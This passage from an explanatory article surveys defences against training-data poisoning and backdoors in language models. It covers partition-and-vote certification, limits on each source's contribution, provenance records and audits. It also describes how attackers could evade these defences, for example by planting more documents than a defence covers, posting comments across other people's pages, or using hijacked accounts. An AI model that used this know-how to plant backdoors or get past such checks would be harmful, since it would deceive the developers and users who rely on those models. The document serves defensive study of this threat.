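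Some of the best audit results come from selected models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had first screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their behaviour on more than half of suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original model. They fixed these rules beforehand, which is good practice, but the rules would have excluded a model whose backdoor fires on one attempt in 50.

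### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Partition-and-vote training gives a guarantee without finding any poison. The developer splits the data into m parts, trains a separate model on each, and answers every question with the option that gets the most votes. A hash of each document determines its part, so adding a document does not move the others.

An added document lands in one part and can corrupt only that part's model. In the worst case, the corrupted model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If k poisoned documents each corrupt a different model, the gap narrows by 2k. The answer is therefore safe if

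V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

where V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. The data need not be clean to begin with. If the gap is this large and at most k documents are poisoned, the ensemble would have given the same answer without them.

For k = 250, the gap must be at least 501 votes, so 500 parts are too few even if every model agrees. In the table, all the losing votes are assumed to go to one runner-up. The last column comes from splitting the largest corpus Souly and colleagues used, 260 billion tokens, and applying their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

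| Parts | Votes the winner needs | Share of the vote | Model size each part can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 501 | 100% | 26 million parameters |
| 1,000 | 751 | 75% | 13 million |
| 2,000 | 1,251 | 63% | 6.5 million |
| 10,000 | 5,251 | 53% | 1.3 million |

A developer who wanted one model of 13 billion parameters would get 501 models of 26 million parameters each, and models that small perform poorly on almost every task. Keeping each model at 13 billion parameters would take 501 times the text and computing to train, and 501 times the computing to produce each answer.

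Fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch, because every model can start from the same pretrained one. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The copies voted on which of about 150 tools to call. For the median test question, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. Training and deploying all 500 copies took under two hours on one graphics processor.

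The ensemble picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The guarantee is only that the answer won't change, so it covers wrong answers too. Running the 500 models one after another raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though running them in parallel on enough processors would bring it back down. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

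Free text is harder to protect, because the models must vote on each token before generating the next. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preference data into 20 parts, a split that can tolerate at most nine poisoned examples. With nine, basic voting could guarantee even the first token of the answer for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. It is easier to guarantee that one particular harmful text won't appear, since the attacker then has to win the vote for that exact text.

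In practice, voting can do better than its guarantee, which assumes that one poisoned example is enough to corrupt a model. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantee covers with 20 parts, voting cut the attack's success rate on the worst-affected model from 48.9% to 5.7%. This may be because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples.

The same reasoning suggests a weaker but more practical measure for pretraining. Splitting a corpus into three parts would leave about 83 of 250 poisoned documents in each, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. This gives no guarantee, and an attacker could respond by planting 750 poisoned documents.

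The method has two other weak points. All the fine-tuned copies share one pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining would be in every copy, and its output would easily win the vote. Also, when the data is linked, as accounts in a network are, one poisoned item may affect several parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) points out that the choice of hash affects how many parts. If an item can reach three parts, the required gap for k = 250 rises from 501 votes to 1,501.

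### Limits on sources and records of origin

The developer can also hash by website, so that everything from one site goes to the same part. An attacker with a single site can then corrupt only one model, however many documents the site contains, and the vote protects against k poisoned sources instead of k poisoned documents.

Limiting how much any one source can contribute has a similar effect without extra models. With a limit of five documents per website, an attacker needs 50 websites to plant 250 documents. The limit also excludes some good text from large sites, so the developer would need to exempt trusted sites, which attackers would then target.

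Capping any one supplier's share of a fine-tuning set would also directly limit attacks whose effect depends on the poisoned share of the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000.

With records of where each document came from, known as provenance, the developer can continue the search by looking for linked sources. In the earlier example, a phrase appeared in 350 documents, about 100 of them innocent. If the attacker was limited to five documents per site, the other 250 came from 50 websites, which the attacker might have registered in the same week. If the innocent documents came from 100 sites registered evenly over ten years, an average of about 0.2 of those sites would have been registered in any given week. Finding 50 sites registered in one week would therefore identify nearly the whole group, and the developer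 could then remove everything else those sites supplied, including documents without the phrase. Storing a 16-byte identifier with each document adds only 16 gigabytes to a corpus of a billion documents.

Provenance is much less useful when the attacker writes on other people's pages. The bots that Graf and colleagues simulated would spread their comments so widely that a cap per website would hardly affect them. A crawl also seldom identifies the commenter. Dropping comment sections would prevent this kind of attack, and few of the pages in their study had comment sections. Hijacked accounts and websites that change hands raise the same problem, because the record shows a trusted source.

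A company that collects fine-tuning data from registered contributors has better records. If each contributor may supply up to ten examples, an attacker would need ten accounts to insert the 100 poisoned examples that Furukawa and Oprea used, and the company could compare those accounts' logins and payment details. *Phantom Transfer* recommends combining provenance with checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model, but does not test provenance.

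### Comparing the measures

| Measure | When it acts | What the defender must have | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | After a clue | The trigger or another shared phrase | One reading of the corpus |
| Influence tracing | After a clue | An example of the behaviour, the model and its training data | About one training pass, or less with a shortlist |
| Audit by conversation | Before release | Some idea of what to ask about | Thousands of conversations |
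| Audit of activations | Before release | The weights and a clean model to compare | A short fine-tuning run |
| Partition-and-vote | During training and use | An upper limit on k | m models for every answer |
| Source limits | Before training | Reliable records of origin | Some good data |
| Checks on actions | During use | Rules about which actions are dangerous | A check on every action |

The last row covers software that inspects what a model is about to do. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that call tools, notes that such checks need neither the model's weights nor its training data. A check that blocks unapproved commands would stop Hu and colleagues' backdoor whatever its trigger, but could do nothing about a model that subtly favours one company.

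The effort needed to find a poisoned group depends more on what the defender knows than on the group's size. A defender who knows the exact trigger can find every copy in two hours of reading. One who only suspects a topic has to try one possibility after another, and for one who lacks even that, the conversational audits above mostly fail on backdoored models. Voting requires the least knowledge, but the developer still has to choose k, the number of poisoned examples to protect against, and choosing 250 gives no guarantee against an attacker who planted 300.

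Several of these measures work only if the developer prepares for them. Clean training weakens backdoors slowly, so a user may stumble on a trigger long after release. Tracing it requires the exact text the model trained on, after filtering and deduplication, and a record of each document's source. Six terabytes of storage costs little compared with a training run, and the developer cannot rebuild the corpus later because the web will have changed.
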